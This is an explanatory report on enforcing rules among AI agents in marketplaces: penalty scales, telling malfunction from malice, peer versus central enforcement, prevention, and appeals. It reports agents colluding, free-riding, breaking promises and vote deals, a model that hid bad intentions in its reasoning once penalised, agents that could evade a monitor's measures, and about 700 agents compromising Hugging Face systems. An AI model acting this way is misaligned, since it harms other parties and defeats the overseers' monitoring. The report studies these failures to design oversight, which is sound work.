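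Severe market division occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules, in 44% when the prompt merely forbade collusion, and in 6% with penalties. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It blocked another 244 suspensions because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

This is good evidence that penalties can change the behaviour of AI agents that are told about them. But these agents also kept notes from earlier rounds, so the experiment does not show that a penalty works on an agent that forgets it. It compared graduated penalties with no penalties, rather than with flat ones. The program penalised the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so agents might learn to avoid those patterns while still colluding in other ways.

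Some programs learn directly from penalties. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs adjusted their strategies as they played, and a large enough penalty for high prices almost eliminated collusion. But a host usually cannot retrain an operator's model, and penalties in training can backfire. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which penalising a model for the bad intentions in its written reasoning led it to hide them and keep misbehaving. Hosts face a similar risk if they penalise operators mainly for what their agents' logs show, because operators may then log less.

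Other agents could also penalize an offender. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that those dealing with it lower its standing in proportion to the violation and restore it once the offender has made amends. This would contain the offender, but nobody knows whether other agents' disapproval would change how it behaves later.

Arbel and colleagues instead propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI agents, that would hold money and computing power in its own name. Agents that needed those resources to reach their goals would have a reason to avoid fines. Until something like this exists, a penalty must reach the operator to deter anyone.

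### Which agents a penalty should cover

The right scope for a penalty depends on what caused the violation. If an attacker has taken over one agent or its notes have become corrupted, the host needs to stop only that agent. If the operator wrote bad instructions or intended the violation, all of the operator's agents are suspect. A fault in the model may affect every agent that runs on it, whoever operates them.

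A host can often tell these cases apart by comparing different operators' agents that run on the same model. Suppose reviewers find that 30 of 100 listings from one operator's agents are false. If only two of 100 listings from the other operators' agents are false, the first operator's instructions are the likely cause, but if 28 are false, the model is the more likely cause.

When the fault is in the model, the host should withdraw only the affected right from the agents that use that model, and should not record a violation against their operators. An operator could regain the right by adding its own check on listings. Suspending every agent that uses a popular model would punish many operators for a fault they did not create and could not repair.

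If a penalty is tied to an agent's ID, a new copy of the agent escapes it, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer might change a model by 1% and present it as a new agent with a clean record. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses one remedy, in which new agents inherit their creators' reputation. An operator with one suspended agent would then start its next agent on the same step of the scale. Similarly, police in California send notices of driverless cars' traffic violations to the company, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

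A host that adds up violations by operator has to allow for how many agents each operator runs. If each agent has a 0.5% chance of being falsely flagged in a given week, an honest company with 10,000 agents would receive about 50 false flags a week, while a student with one agent would receive about one every four years. The host should therefore compare violations per 1,000 checked actions rather than totals.

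### Telling malfunction from malice

A host that treats every error as misconduct will punish operators for software bugs. California's treatment of the driverless-car company Pony.AI shows how harmful that can be. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign after a rounding error made the driving software shut down. The DMV quickly revoked the company's permit. Pony.AI corrected the code immediately, and federal safety regulators accepted the repair for the three affected cars. But the DMV did not restore the permit until 2022, and then required a safety driver. Under a quarantine, the company's return would have depended on the repair.

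Johnson's protocol is designed to distinguish broken agents from malicious ones by the pattern of their errors. Errors scattered at random suggest a malfunction, while errors that consistently favour bad entries or work against good ones suggest intent. Suppose an agent reviews 50 good entries and 50 bad ones and gets 20 wrong. If it rejected ten good entries and accepted ten bad ones, it may simply be broken. If it accepted 20 bad entries and rejected no good ones, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because random errors would all fall that way less than once in a million times.

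Even so, a consistent pattern does not prove malice. A bug that makes an agent too lenient would produce the same 20 errors, and a malicious agent could deliberately make some random errors to look broken. The host should also ask who gained from the errors and whether the operator reported the problem.

Quarantine under Johnson's protocol reduces the agent's voting weight and sends its contributions to a low-priority queue. The operator can start the quarantine by reporting a fault, and the agent can return to full participation after repair. The protocol sets a deadline for the repair because otherwise reviewers would waste time on agents that nobody was fixing. If the operator misses the deadline, the ordinary penalties apply. A host might also limit how often an operator can blame the same bug.

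No evidence from practice supports any of this yet, and Johnson's simulation never triggered the penalties. Johnson suggests that reputation scores may have limited the harm before any agent collected enough violations, or that the thresholds may have been too lenient. The simulation also did not test separately whether quarantine helps.

### The case for waiting until the third flag

Suppose a monitor has a 0.5% chance each week of wrongly flagging any given honest agent, independently of other weeks and agents. If the host expels agents at the first flag, it will lose 1 − 0.995⁵², or about 23%, of its honest agents in a year. If it waits for the third flag, it will lose about 0.2%.

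Waiting for a third flag also gives violators more time. If the monitor catches a violator in 30% of weeks, the violator lasts about 3.3 weeks on average (1/0.3) when the host expels it at the first flag, and 10 weeks (3/0.3) when the host waits for the third.

Whether waiting for the third flag is worthwhile depends on how many violators there are and how much damage they do. With 980 honest agents and 20 violators, waiting saves about 223 honest agents from expulsion in a year but allows about 133 extra weeks of violations. Waiting is therefore better if wrongly expelling an honest agent does more harm than about four days of one violator's activity. That is plausible if the violators write clumsy product descriptions, but not if they steal money.

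Intermediate penalties improve the tradeoff. If the host slows a violator to a tenth of its speed after the first flag, the violator does only as much damage in the remaining 6.7 weeks as it would in 0.67 weeks at full speed. The total damage is then equivalent to about four weeks at full speed instead of ten. This works only if the monitor still catches the violator in 30% of weeks, so reviewers need to check a larger share of its actions. If they check the same share as before, they will take much longer to catch it, and slowing it down will prevent little damage.

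Flags should also expire. If they stay on the record forever, about 14% of honest agents will have three false flags after five years. If each flag lapses after six months, only about 1% will ever have three at once. Expiry would do little for a violator that the monitor catches every three weeks or so, but a patient violator could space out its violations.

### When copies share an error

The calculation assumed that false flags were independent. But a thousand copies of one agent may all trigger the same false flag in the same week, for example because they write dates in a format that the monitor mistakes for attempted fraud. The average is still five false flags a week, but they now arrive 1,000 at a time, about once every four years. If the host expels agents at the first flag, it has a 23% chance each year of losing all the copies.

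Waiting for a third flag offers little protection if the cause persists, because every copy could have three flags within three days. The host should therefore have a person look for a shared cause before any agent moves up the scale, and count flags with the same cause as one. Many similar flags at once are a reason to examine the monitor as well as the agents.

The violations can also be real. The California State Assembly reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic signals failed. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo later updated its software to handle such blackouts better. Penalising each stop separately would have brought the company to the maximum penalty within an evening, but treating them all as one minor violation would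 have ignored the blocked streets. A host would do better to judge the operator's fault by the number of separate causes and to use the total harm to decide how quickly and widely to restrict the agents.

### Grave acts

Some acts are too dangerous for a scale that begins with a notice. In July 2026, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over five days. A host that gave each agent a notice for its first offence would have sent about 700 notices while the attack continued.

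When an agent appears to be stealing money, leaking private data or spreading malicious code, the host should suspend it first and review the evidence afterwards. Even weak evidence can justify a suspension. Suppose an agent could take $5,000 before anyone reviews the case, while a mistaken three-day suspension would cost an honest operator $50. Suspension is then the better choice if the chance that the theft is real is more than about 1%. If expulsion would cost an honest operator $2,000, the same calculation would require a chance of more than about 29%. Since the suspension has already stopped the transfers, the host can wait for the review before deciding whether to expel the agent.

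The host also needs a rule for cases that nobody resolves in time. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI now requires its staff to pause suspicious agent activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Under California's new rules, officials can declare an area off limits in an emergency, and driverless-car companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, even if the cars have done nothing wrong.

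Fast suspensions invite false reports. For example, a seller might accuse a rival's agent of theft just before a busy weekend. A host could adapt the procedure for dangerous content in Johnson's protocol. Anyone can file an urgent report, a designated reviewer quickly assesses it, and the protocol hides the content if the report seems credible. A full review follows, and a reporter whose claim proves unfounded loses more reputation than they would in an ordinary dispute.

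### Fair penalties and swift exclusion

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, calls for institutions for AI agents but not for more punishment. It argues that penalties depend on the institutions around them, which have to make them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. The paper also warns of punishment cascades and failures of repair, and proposes experiments that vary how groups of agents enforce rules and recover from violations.

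In a marketplace, an interpretable penalty would make clear to the operator which act broke which rule and what it must do to regain its standing. A legitimate penalty would come from someone with the authority to impose it, under rules that existed before the act. A proportional penalty would match the harm and the operator's fault, and a reversible one would end after a repair or a successful appeal. Reversibility helps prevent cascades of mistaken penalties. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a possible system in which agents must refuse to deal with a sanctioned agent or risk sanctions themselves. One mistaken penalty there could spread to every agent that kept dealing with the innocent one, and the host would need a way to undo the original penalty and all that followed from it.

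Swift exclusion has advantages over a scale that meets these conditions. It takes less of reviewers' time, because they do not have to follow an agent through several steps. It also removes agents whose faults nobody understands, which milder restrictions may not do. Less than two months after Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, one of its remaining cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Halving the fleet had not made each car safer. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging.

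Operators can also exploit a graduated scale by using new names. If each name gets two warnings before expulsion, an operator with 100 names can be caught 200 times without losing any of them. The scale therefore suits only agents whose operators the host can identify. An agent with no known operator should start with few rights and lose them at the first clear violation, since there is nobody to warn or to repair the damage.

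But a host can act quickly and still meet the four conditions. A suspension stops an agent as quickly as an expulsion does, and the host can reverse it. It is also proportional if the possible harm is large, even when the evidence is still weak. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) similarly opposes excluding agents indiscriminately but accepts blocking them where someone has shown harm, and it considers Wikipedia's treatment of TomWikiAssist compatible with this position.

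Interpretability is the hardest condition to reconcile with swift action. A detailed explanation helps an honest operator repair its agent, but it can also help a fraudster avoid detection. The host can usually identify the act and the rule it broke without revealing how its monitor found the violation. But if the monitor may be wrong, the operator needs a way to challenge the finding, and the host may have to show the evidence to an independent reviewer rather than to the operator.

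## Choosing who enforces the rules

After setting its scale of penalties, a host has to decide who applies them. The agents could penalise one another, as the fishers of Alanya did, or the host could run a central program that detects violations and imposes the penalties. In laboratory experiments, people who could punish one another usually contributed more, although most participants in one study preferred to pay a common punisher. Experiments with AI agents are newer and smaller, and give less support to punishment by fellow members.

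### Agents that fine one another

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts for AI agents an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running on the same language model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose a community and contributed as many of the tokens as it liked to that community's project. The researchers multiplied each community's total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. Members of the community with sanctions could then use another 20 tokens to reward or punish one another, or keep them. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

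If all seven agents join the community with sanctions, each token contributed to the project returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to each of them. An agent that contributes its 20 tokens gets only 4.6 back, so it gains 15.4 by keeping everything. It takes six punishment tokens, which remove 18 tokens, to cancel that gain, because five remove only 15.

Suppose one agent spends all six tokens, and the free-rider contributes everything in the next round. The punisher has paid 6 tokens and earns 4.6 more, while the other five agents each earn the same 4.6 without paying. Even if the improvement lasts and the punisher recovers its money, it stays 6 tokens behind the other five. Each agent therefore does best if another agent punishes, a problem known as second-order free-riding. The six agents could have shared the cost at one token each, but they could not communicate, and their labels changed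 every round. The group also loses 24 tokens, the 6 spent on punishment and the 18 taken from the free-rider.

The table compares the results with those for people in the original experiment. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
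| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished. Every model used more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. Rewards cost the group nothing, because they only move tokens from one agent to another. It is unclear whether they caused the cooperation, since the agents may have been inclined to contribute anyway. GPT-4o-mini, for example, contributed a fair amount even though it often chose the community without sanctions.

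The reasoning models contributed less, and o1-mini's written explanations included the argument that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. Even with punishment available, agents on o3-mini at high effort averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Without punishment, the same contributions would have given them about 47.5 each, so punishment probably reduced each agent's payoff by about ten tokens a round. The o3-mini and o1-preview figures each come from a single run. All of these models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025.

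In another experiment, the option to punish slightly lowered AI agents' contributions to a shared pot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used the four-player game by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. An agent gained 12 tokens by keeping everything, so four punishment tokens would cancel the gain. Among people, the option to punish had raised contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to 15. Among the agents, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model.

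At three of the six model sizes, the agents that contributed most received the most punishment. Among people, such punishment can be revenge by free-riders, but Teo found almost no relationship between the punishment an agent received in one round and what it gave out in the next. At two of these sizes, the pattern appeared in the first round, before any agent had a reason for revenge. The largest model instead punished low contributors more. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

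The study is recent, but it used small models from 2024, in the Qwen 2.5 family. Software also extracted each punishment from the agent's reply and counted replies it could not read as no punishment. The study is therefore weak evidence about current agents. It does show that when a rule works among people, a host cannot assume that agents will use it the same way.

### Elected managers

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) let only one agent punish the others. Five agents played 20 rounds of a similar game. A manager saw what each agent had contributed, while the others saw only the total. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round from its own earnings on punishment, and each token again took three from the punished agent. An agent gained 13.6 tokens by keeping everything, so five punishment tokens cancelled the gain, and the manager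 could deter two free-riders at once. In most versions, the agents elected a manager every five rounds.

Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16% of cases when they had no manager and could not talk, in 95% when they could talk but had no manager, and in 100% when they had both. For Qwen Plus, the figure was 62% with talking alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager as well, depending on how the group chose the manager. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from communication.

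Groups that mixed five of the six models give a cleaner test of the manager's effect, because their agents could talk with or without one. With an elected manager, agents in every mix contributed something at least 99% of the time. Without one, that rate stayed about the same in the mix that excluded Qwen but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the other five. In the groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two agents contributed almost nothing by the last round. But four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing without any manager. An enforcer seems to matter most when a group has more free-riders than its other members can influence by example.

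These numbers are rough. Seyedin and colleagues ran each version only five times, and Gemini's share without talk or a manager was 96% in one experiment and 55.5% in another. They also counted an agent as cooperative if it contributed anything at all, even one token out of 20.

The experiment also showed problems with electing a manager. When the job was unpaid, only agents running on Claude and Qwen privately offered favours for votes. When it paid 5 tokens a round, agents on five of the six models did so. The voter or the manager usually broke these deals, and only 18% of those the researchers could trace were kept. Groups whose agents all ran on one model never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Elections may therefore do little to remove a poor enforcer.

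When agents could see whom the manager had punished, Claude and Grok never broke a promise about how much they would contribute. When punishment was anonymous, Claude broke about 2% of its promises and Grok about 4%. Qwen broke about 21% either way. Publishing penalties may therefore lead some agents to keep slightly more of their promises, though a host may need to protect operators' privacy.

Agents that were good members did not always manage well. GPT-4o contributed in nearly every round but seldom used its power to punish, and it ranked fifth of six as a manager. Grok, which rarely contributed by itself, was among the best managers. A host that wants agents as enforcers should test them in that role, since a high reputation score for ordinary work may be a poor guide to how well they enforce rules.

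### Agreements and automatic payments

In the experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, people did fairly well when they could talk repeatedly, and best when they had agreed to a system of fines. Dante's *Behavior in Silico* repeated the experiment with language-model agents and reproduced its central results. According to Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026), the agents in that replication earned the maximum when they could make agreements and impose sanctions but, unlike the people in the original experiment, failed when they could only communicate. If so, agents need the threat of penalties to keep their promises more than people do. But Seyedin's agents contributed much more often once they could talk in public, so the value of talk evidently depends on the game and the models.

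*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each agent to maximise its own points. In games played only once, the newer models nearly always made the selfish choice, whether or not they were reasoning models. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. A host should therefore not count on newer models to cooperate as some 2024 models did.

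The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile, including a contract. In the simplest game, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. A lone defector now ends with 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. If the other agent defects, an agent that cooperates gets 2 points from the payment, while one that also defects ends with only 1.

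The agents proposed contracts, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winning contract. Software then made the payments, so no agent had to volunteer to punish others. Contracts achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% without any such arrangement. A mediator, a program that chooses for the agents that delegate to it, achieved 70%. Repeated play with the same partner achieved 59%.

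Reputation, where agents changed partners every round and could see each new partner's past behavior, achieved only 23% to 32%. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and giving them more history made the results worse. Enforcement by fellow members relies on agents treating good and bad conduct differently, and these agents often failed to reward good conduct.

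Tewolde and colleagues did not test an option to pay for punishment, so their results cannot show how much better contracts are than fines between agents. The contracts also depended on an enforcer that always paid correctly. A host can come closest to this by holding a deposit from each party and paying it out under terms they have agreed. This works better for late deliveries, which software can verify, than for careless book reviews.

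### A central program with public rules

A central program issued the fines in the simulated markets of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, described earlier. It followed what they call a governance graph, a public chart of the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. An agent starts as active and can be warned, fined or suspended. The researchers fixed the chart before the first round, in a file that also set out the evidence each move requires, the penalty and how long it lasts.

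One part of the program looks for evidence in public market data. It uses fixed formulas and no language model, so an agent's arguments cannot change the results. One formula adds the squares of the firms' market shares for a product. If two firms each make half, the result is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If one makes 80 units and the other 5, it is about 0.89, which suggests they have divided the market. Other formulas check whether the firms change their output together and whether each concentrates on one product.

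A separate part imposes penalties, but only those that the file allows for an agent in that position. For example, a firm cannot go straight from active to suspended. The file also sets out how penalties end or shrink. A warning expires, and after two rounds of healthier competition a firm gets a credit that lowers its fine by one level. It gets no relief while market concentration is above 0.65, roughly a 77–23 split. The program records each decision and its evidence in a log that it can add to but not edit. The log also contains a code computed from the rule file, which lets an auditor check that nobody has changed the rules since.

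Merely forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reliably reduce it. Severe cases fell slightly, but the drop could easily be due to chance, and for pairs of firms running on GPT-5 Mini, the average level of collusion was higher with the prohibition than without. The central program cut severe cases from 50% to 5.6% of runs and lowered the average level for all six combinations of models.

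The program had to take at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs to get this result, and the first penalty took effect in about the fifth round. Collusion was still strong or severe in 24% of runs, down from 71%. The researchers chose the fines after trying several settings in the same kind of market, so the program might do less well in a different kind of market.

The prohibition and the program differ in the way that norms and rules do for Ostrom and the political scientist Sue Crawford. A norm tells people what they must or must not do, while a rule adds an "or else". A companion paper to the market study, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), argues that an instruction in a prompt is only a norm. An agent may follow it, but faces no penalty if it doesn't.

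### When a penalty makes compliance pay

The companion paper also proves that a large enough penalty can make compliance each agent's best choice. Suppose every agent is following a rule, and the most any of them could gain by breaking it alone is g. If the program always imposes a penalty larger than g, the violator is worse off than if it had complied. In the game with seven agents, g is 15.4 tokens, so a fine of 16 tokens for every violation would be enough, even if the agents didn't care about one another or about the rule.

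Detection is rarely certain. If the program catches violations with probability p, the fine has to be at least g/p, as with the deposits described earlier. In this game, that is about 31 tokens when p is 50% and 62 when it is 25%. A lone free-rider has only about 47 tokens after the project pays out, so the program could not collect 62 without a deposit.

Mistaken fines weaken deterrence as well. If the program also fines a compliant agent with probability q, breaking the rule raises the chance of a fine by only p − q. With p at 50% and q at 10%, the fine must be at least 15.4/0.4, or about 39 tokens instead of 31. If q equaled p, a fine of any size would give agents no reason to comply.

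Rising fines make up for some missed violations. Suppose that dividing a market raises a firm's profit from $800 to $1,000 a round. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of profit, or $350 in this example. It would deter the firm only if the program caught the firm in at least 57% of rounds. The highest fine was the full $1,000, which would deter the firm with only a 20% chance of detection.

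The designer also has to know g. In a laboratory game it follows from the payoffs, but the host of a marketplace does not know what an operator earns from a batch of fake reviews. Agents may not know the payoff of an action either. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) points out that most simulations of shared resources give agents this information, whereas people often cooperate without it. A host could set the fine high to be safe, but every mistaken fine would then cost an honest operator more.

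The proof covers one violator at a time. Two firms that collude may each gain more than either could by acting alone, so each firm's fine has to exceed its gain from colluding. The market experiment allowed for this by comparing profits under collusion with profits under competition.

Finally, the theory assumes that agents respond to what they stand to gain or lose, and many apparently do not. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents 40 units and had them contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, all of them risked losing what they had kept. If every agent gave an equal share of 20, the group reached the target and each kept 20. If nobody gave anything, each kept on average 36 units when the risk of loss was 10%, but only 4 when it was 90%. Giving nothing was therefore better for the group at low risk,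 and reaching the target was better at high risk.

Four of the five models gave about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five also gave when there was no risk. Several models correctly identified which choice paid more but did not change what they gave. When the instructions said only the agent's own cash mattered, most models gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its share at high risk.

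A host may therefore find that such agents comply without a fine, or that they keep breaking a rule however large the fine is. It can test this by varying the fine in a trial and checking whether their conduct changes. Even if the agents ignore the fine, their operators may respond to it by changing the agents' instructions.

### Preventing violations instead of punishing them

Research on rules for software agents, which goes back to the 1990s, distinguishes regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from enforcement, which detects and penalises it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used both. Their simulation prevented firms from exceeding their production capacity and set a suspended firm's output to zero. But it could not block collusion in the same way, because each production decision was permissible and only the pattern over several rounds revealed a violation.

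Prevention is particularly useful with AI agents because it works even if an agent remembers nothing, has no money and has no known operator. A marketplace whose server refuses any payment above a customer's limit does not have to work out how large a fine would deter an agent from overspending.

Ruan and Zhang propose to go much further. In their design, agents write the rules of their own economy as programs on a blockchain, and software checks each proposed rule against a human-written constitution before it can take effect. They describe unconstitutional rules as "impossible, not merely punishable", but this is true only of conflicts the software can detect. It can confirm that a budget stays below a ceiling, but it would struggle to judge whether a rule treats newcomers fairly.

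A lock can also block acts that nobody objects to. Suppose a marketplace handles 10,000 purchases a day and holds every payment above $200 until the customer confirms it. If 300 payments are that large and each takes half a minute to confirm, customers spend a total of two and a half hours a day confirming them. If three of those payments are unauthorised and average $600, the lock prevents a loss of $1,800. With a limit of $20, the marketplace might hold 6,000 payments a day, and confirming them would take 50 hours. Many customers would probably start to confirm without reading.

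Punishment leaves more room for judgement than prevention does. The villagers of Hirano who cut poles on the closed mountain had a good reason, and the village could consider it when setting the fine. If a locked gate had kept them out, they would have lost their vegetables. Preventive measures also block only the routes that their designers thought of, so a host that uses them still has to watch for unexpected behaviour, such as the attempted misuse of Wikipedia's citation tool.

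### Matching the enforcer to the rule

Prevention suits rules that a server can check before an agent acts, such as limits on spending, access to private data and requests per minute. A central program that imposes penalties suits violations that software can measure but only over time, such as repeated late deliveries or agents dividing up a market. Nobody has to volunteer to enforce these rules, and the host can pay the fines into a common fund, whereas punishment in the token games destroyed wealth. However, agents may learn to satisfy the program's formula while defeating its purpose, and a faulty formula penalises every honest agent that triggers it.

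Fellow agents are more useful where a rule needs judgement, for example on whether a reviewer has read a paper carefully. The experiments give little reason to let agents punish at their own expense, because the agents tended to reward instead or punished the wrong members. A host can ask them for evidence, pay them from the common fund and leave the penalty to a program or a person. Similarly, in some Japanese villages anyone could report a violation, but the village set the fine. Where no host can impose penalties, agents may have to rely on contracts or stop dealing with an offender.

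Most of these conclusions come from games with two to seven agents, and the incentives change as a group grows. If 64 agents played the game with 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6, a free-rider who began contributing would earn each of the others only half a token a round. Cancelling the gain from free-riding would take seven punishment tokens, and a lone punisher would need 14 rounds to recover those tokens, compared with two rounds in the group of seven.

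Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by having language models write a strategy once and turn it into a program. They then simulated users who copied the model and attitude (selfish or collective) that had earned others more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and everyone earned little. The agents had no way to punish, so the study shows that large groups need some enforcement, but not which kind would work.

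The games also leave out most of what makes enforcement hard on a real platform. A contribution of zero is an obvious violation, but people can disagree about whether a product description is misleading. No agent could open extra accounts, use them to vote for itself as manager, or leave for a rival site. The agents also had no separate operators who lost real money and could fix the agents.

A marketplace could test some of this on its own site. It could respond to false listings with only a notice in a randomly chosen half of its product categories, and with a notice and an automatic fine in the other half. After a few months, people who did not know which categories had fines could check a sample of listings from each. Operators who sell in several categories might move their false listings to those without fines, so the marketplace would also have to track where each operator sells.

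## Hearing appeals and changing the rules

Every Thursday at noon, the judges of Valencia's water court sit outside the city's cathedral and settle disputes over irrigation. Each judge, called a syndic, represents one of eight canals. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) explains that the farmers on each canal elect their syndic every two or three years. The syndic must own and farm land there, so the judges are bound by the rules they apply.

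### Valencia's water court

Tribunal de las Aguas' *Operation*, the court's own account, describes how a case runs. A canal guard who catches a farmer taking water out of turn summons the farmer to the next session. The guard or an injured neighbour presents the complaint, and the accused replies. Either side may call witnesses or ask the syndics, who act as judges, to inspect the canal, but nobody brings a lawyer or written documents. The syndics question both sides, confer in front of them and give a verdict on the spot. The syndic of the canal concerned takes no part. If the accused irrigates from the right bank of the river, syndics from the left bank propose the sentence.

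According to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a case can wait only if the accused fails to appear, and then for at most 21 days. The judges receive no salary, and a convicted farmer's only procedural cost is the guards' or bailiff's travel. The register holds a few facts about each case, such as the names, complaint, verdict and date.

The court also reviews the decisions of the people who enforce the rules. Between sessions, a syndic can fine farmers and decide who gets water in a shortage. Any farmer can challenge those decisions at the Thursday session, and the court's verdict is final.

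Mistakes probably did little damage, because the fines were small. Ostrom's account has no early records of Valencia's fines, but nearby Castellón, which ran its canals in a similar way, recorded 441 fines in 1443, most of them a few pennies. She estimates that farmers there had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water and that the guards recorded about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those chances.

The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, calls the court "one of the oldest democratic institutions in the world". In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) doubts that the region's irrigation communities were generally democratic or as stable as Ostrom thought, though he finds that later research supports her account of local autonomy. He also notes that dissatisfied irrigators could once appeal to the king's courts, which provided an outside check on quick local judgments.

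The host of a website could copy the court's speed, its short register and its rule for when a judge must stand aside. But an agent that makes one edit a minute makes 10,080 edits between one Thursday and the next, and a host may have hundreds of cases a week instead of a handful.

### Who may appeal, and against what

The operator should normally bring the appeal, because the operator can fix the agent and the host can hold the operator to its promises. The agent can draft the appeal, but the operator should approve it before it is filed, so that reviewers don't spend time on complaints that no person has read. An agent's penalty should not prevent its operator from appealing, as nearly happened with TomWikiAssist, which had to ask others to file its complaint. Customers sometimes need a right to appeal too. If a marketplace suspends a shopping agent halfway through a return, the customer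 loses the refund.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes trials after serious harms for AI systems that the law might one day treat as persons. The authorities would quarantine the system at once, and a designated agent would then represent it at trial. A host can let operators appeal without first settling whether AI systems have rights.

Platforms have published little about how appeals over AI-generated content would work. Among the social media platforms that *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined, only Reddit and X described appeals when they discussed moderating this content, and neither explained how it would handle appeals about it in particular.

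An operator can't contest a decision without knowing how the host reached it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a standard for the record of a decision. The record must be true, and someone with only the record and the evidence it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far it extends, work through it again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. A notice that reads "policy violation" allows none of these. If a marketplace suspends an agent for a false listing, a better notice would include the listing, the rule, the evidence that the listing was false, and whether a person or a program made the judgment. It would also make clear that the agent may still buy, when the suspension ends and where to appeal.

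The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give much of this information when they restrict someone's content or account. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons, each from a different platform, in the EU's public database. In 18, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the rule applied to the item. The sample is small, a language model did the first coding, and the people affected may have received more detail than the database holds. Still, a legal duty to give reasons evidently does not guarantee useful ones. Software can't guarantee them either, since the format Brandes designed accepts a record that leaves blank the rule, the limits and how to challenge the decision, and a false record passes every automatic check.

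The host should write the record when it makes the decision. US courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. If a marketplace suspended an agent for false listings and the operator then showed that the listings were accurate, the same rule would prevent the marketplace from defending the suspension by citing the agent's speed, and it would have to open a new case to raise that complaint.

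### A worked example of disputes

Johnson's protocol for knowledge bases includes a procedure for disputing accepted entries. An agent with a high reputation challenges an entry and supplies a reason and evidence. A new panel, larger than the first and with none of the original reviewers, then votes on whether to remove the entry. Removal takes a stronger vote than acceptance did.

If the vote is unclear or someone contests it, the case goes to an arbiter, who is an experienced agent or a panel of them. The arbiter checks whether the discussion was fair, whether reviewers answered the arguments and whether anyone manipulated the vote, but does not judge whether the entry is true. If someone contests the arbiter's ruling, the protocol freezes the entry and a person decides.

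These disputes concern entries, and a host would have to change several steps to use the same process for penalties. Only agents with good scores may file a dispute, but a penalty lowers an agent's score, so an agent punished by mistake could lose the right to object. The higher threshold for removing an entry protects established articles from constant attack, but it would also make mistaken penalties harder to overturn. To overturn a penalty, an operator should have to show only that the evidence does not support it.

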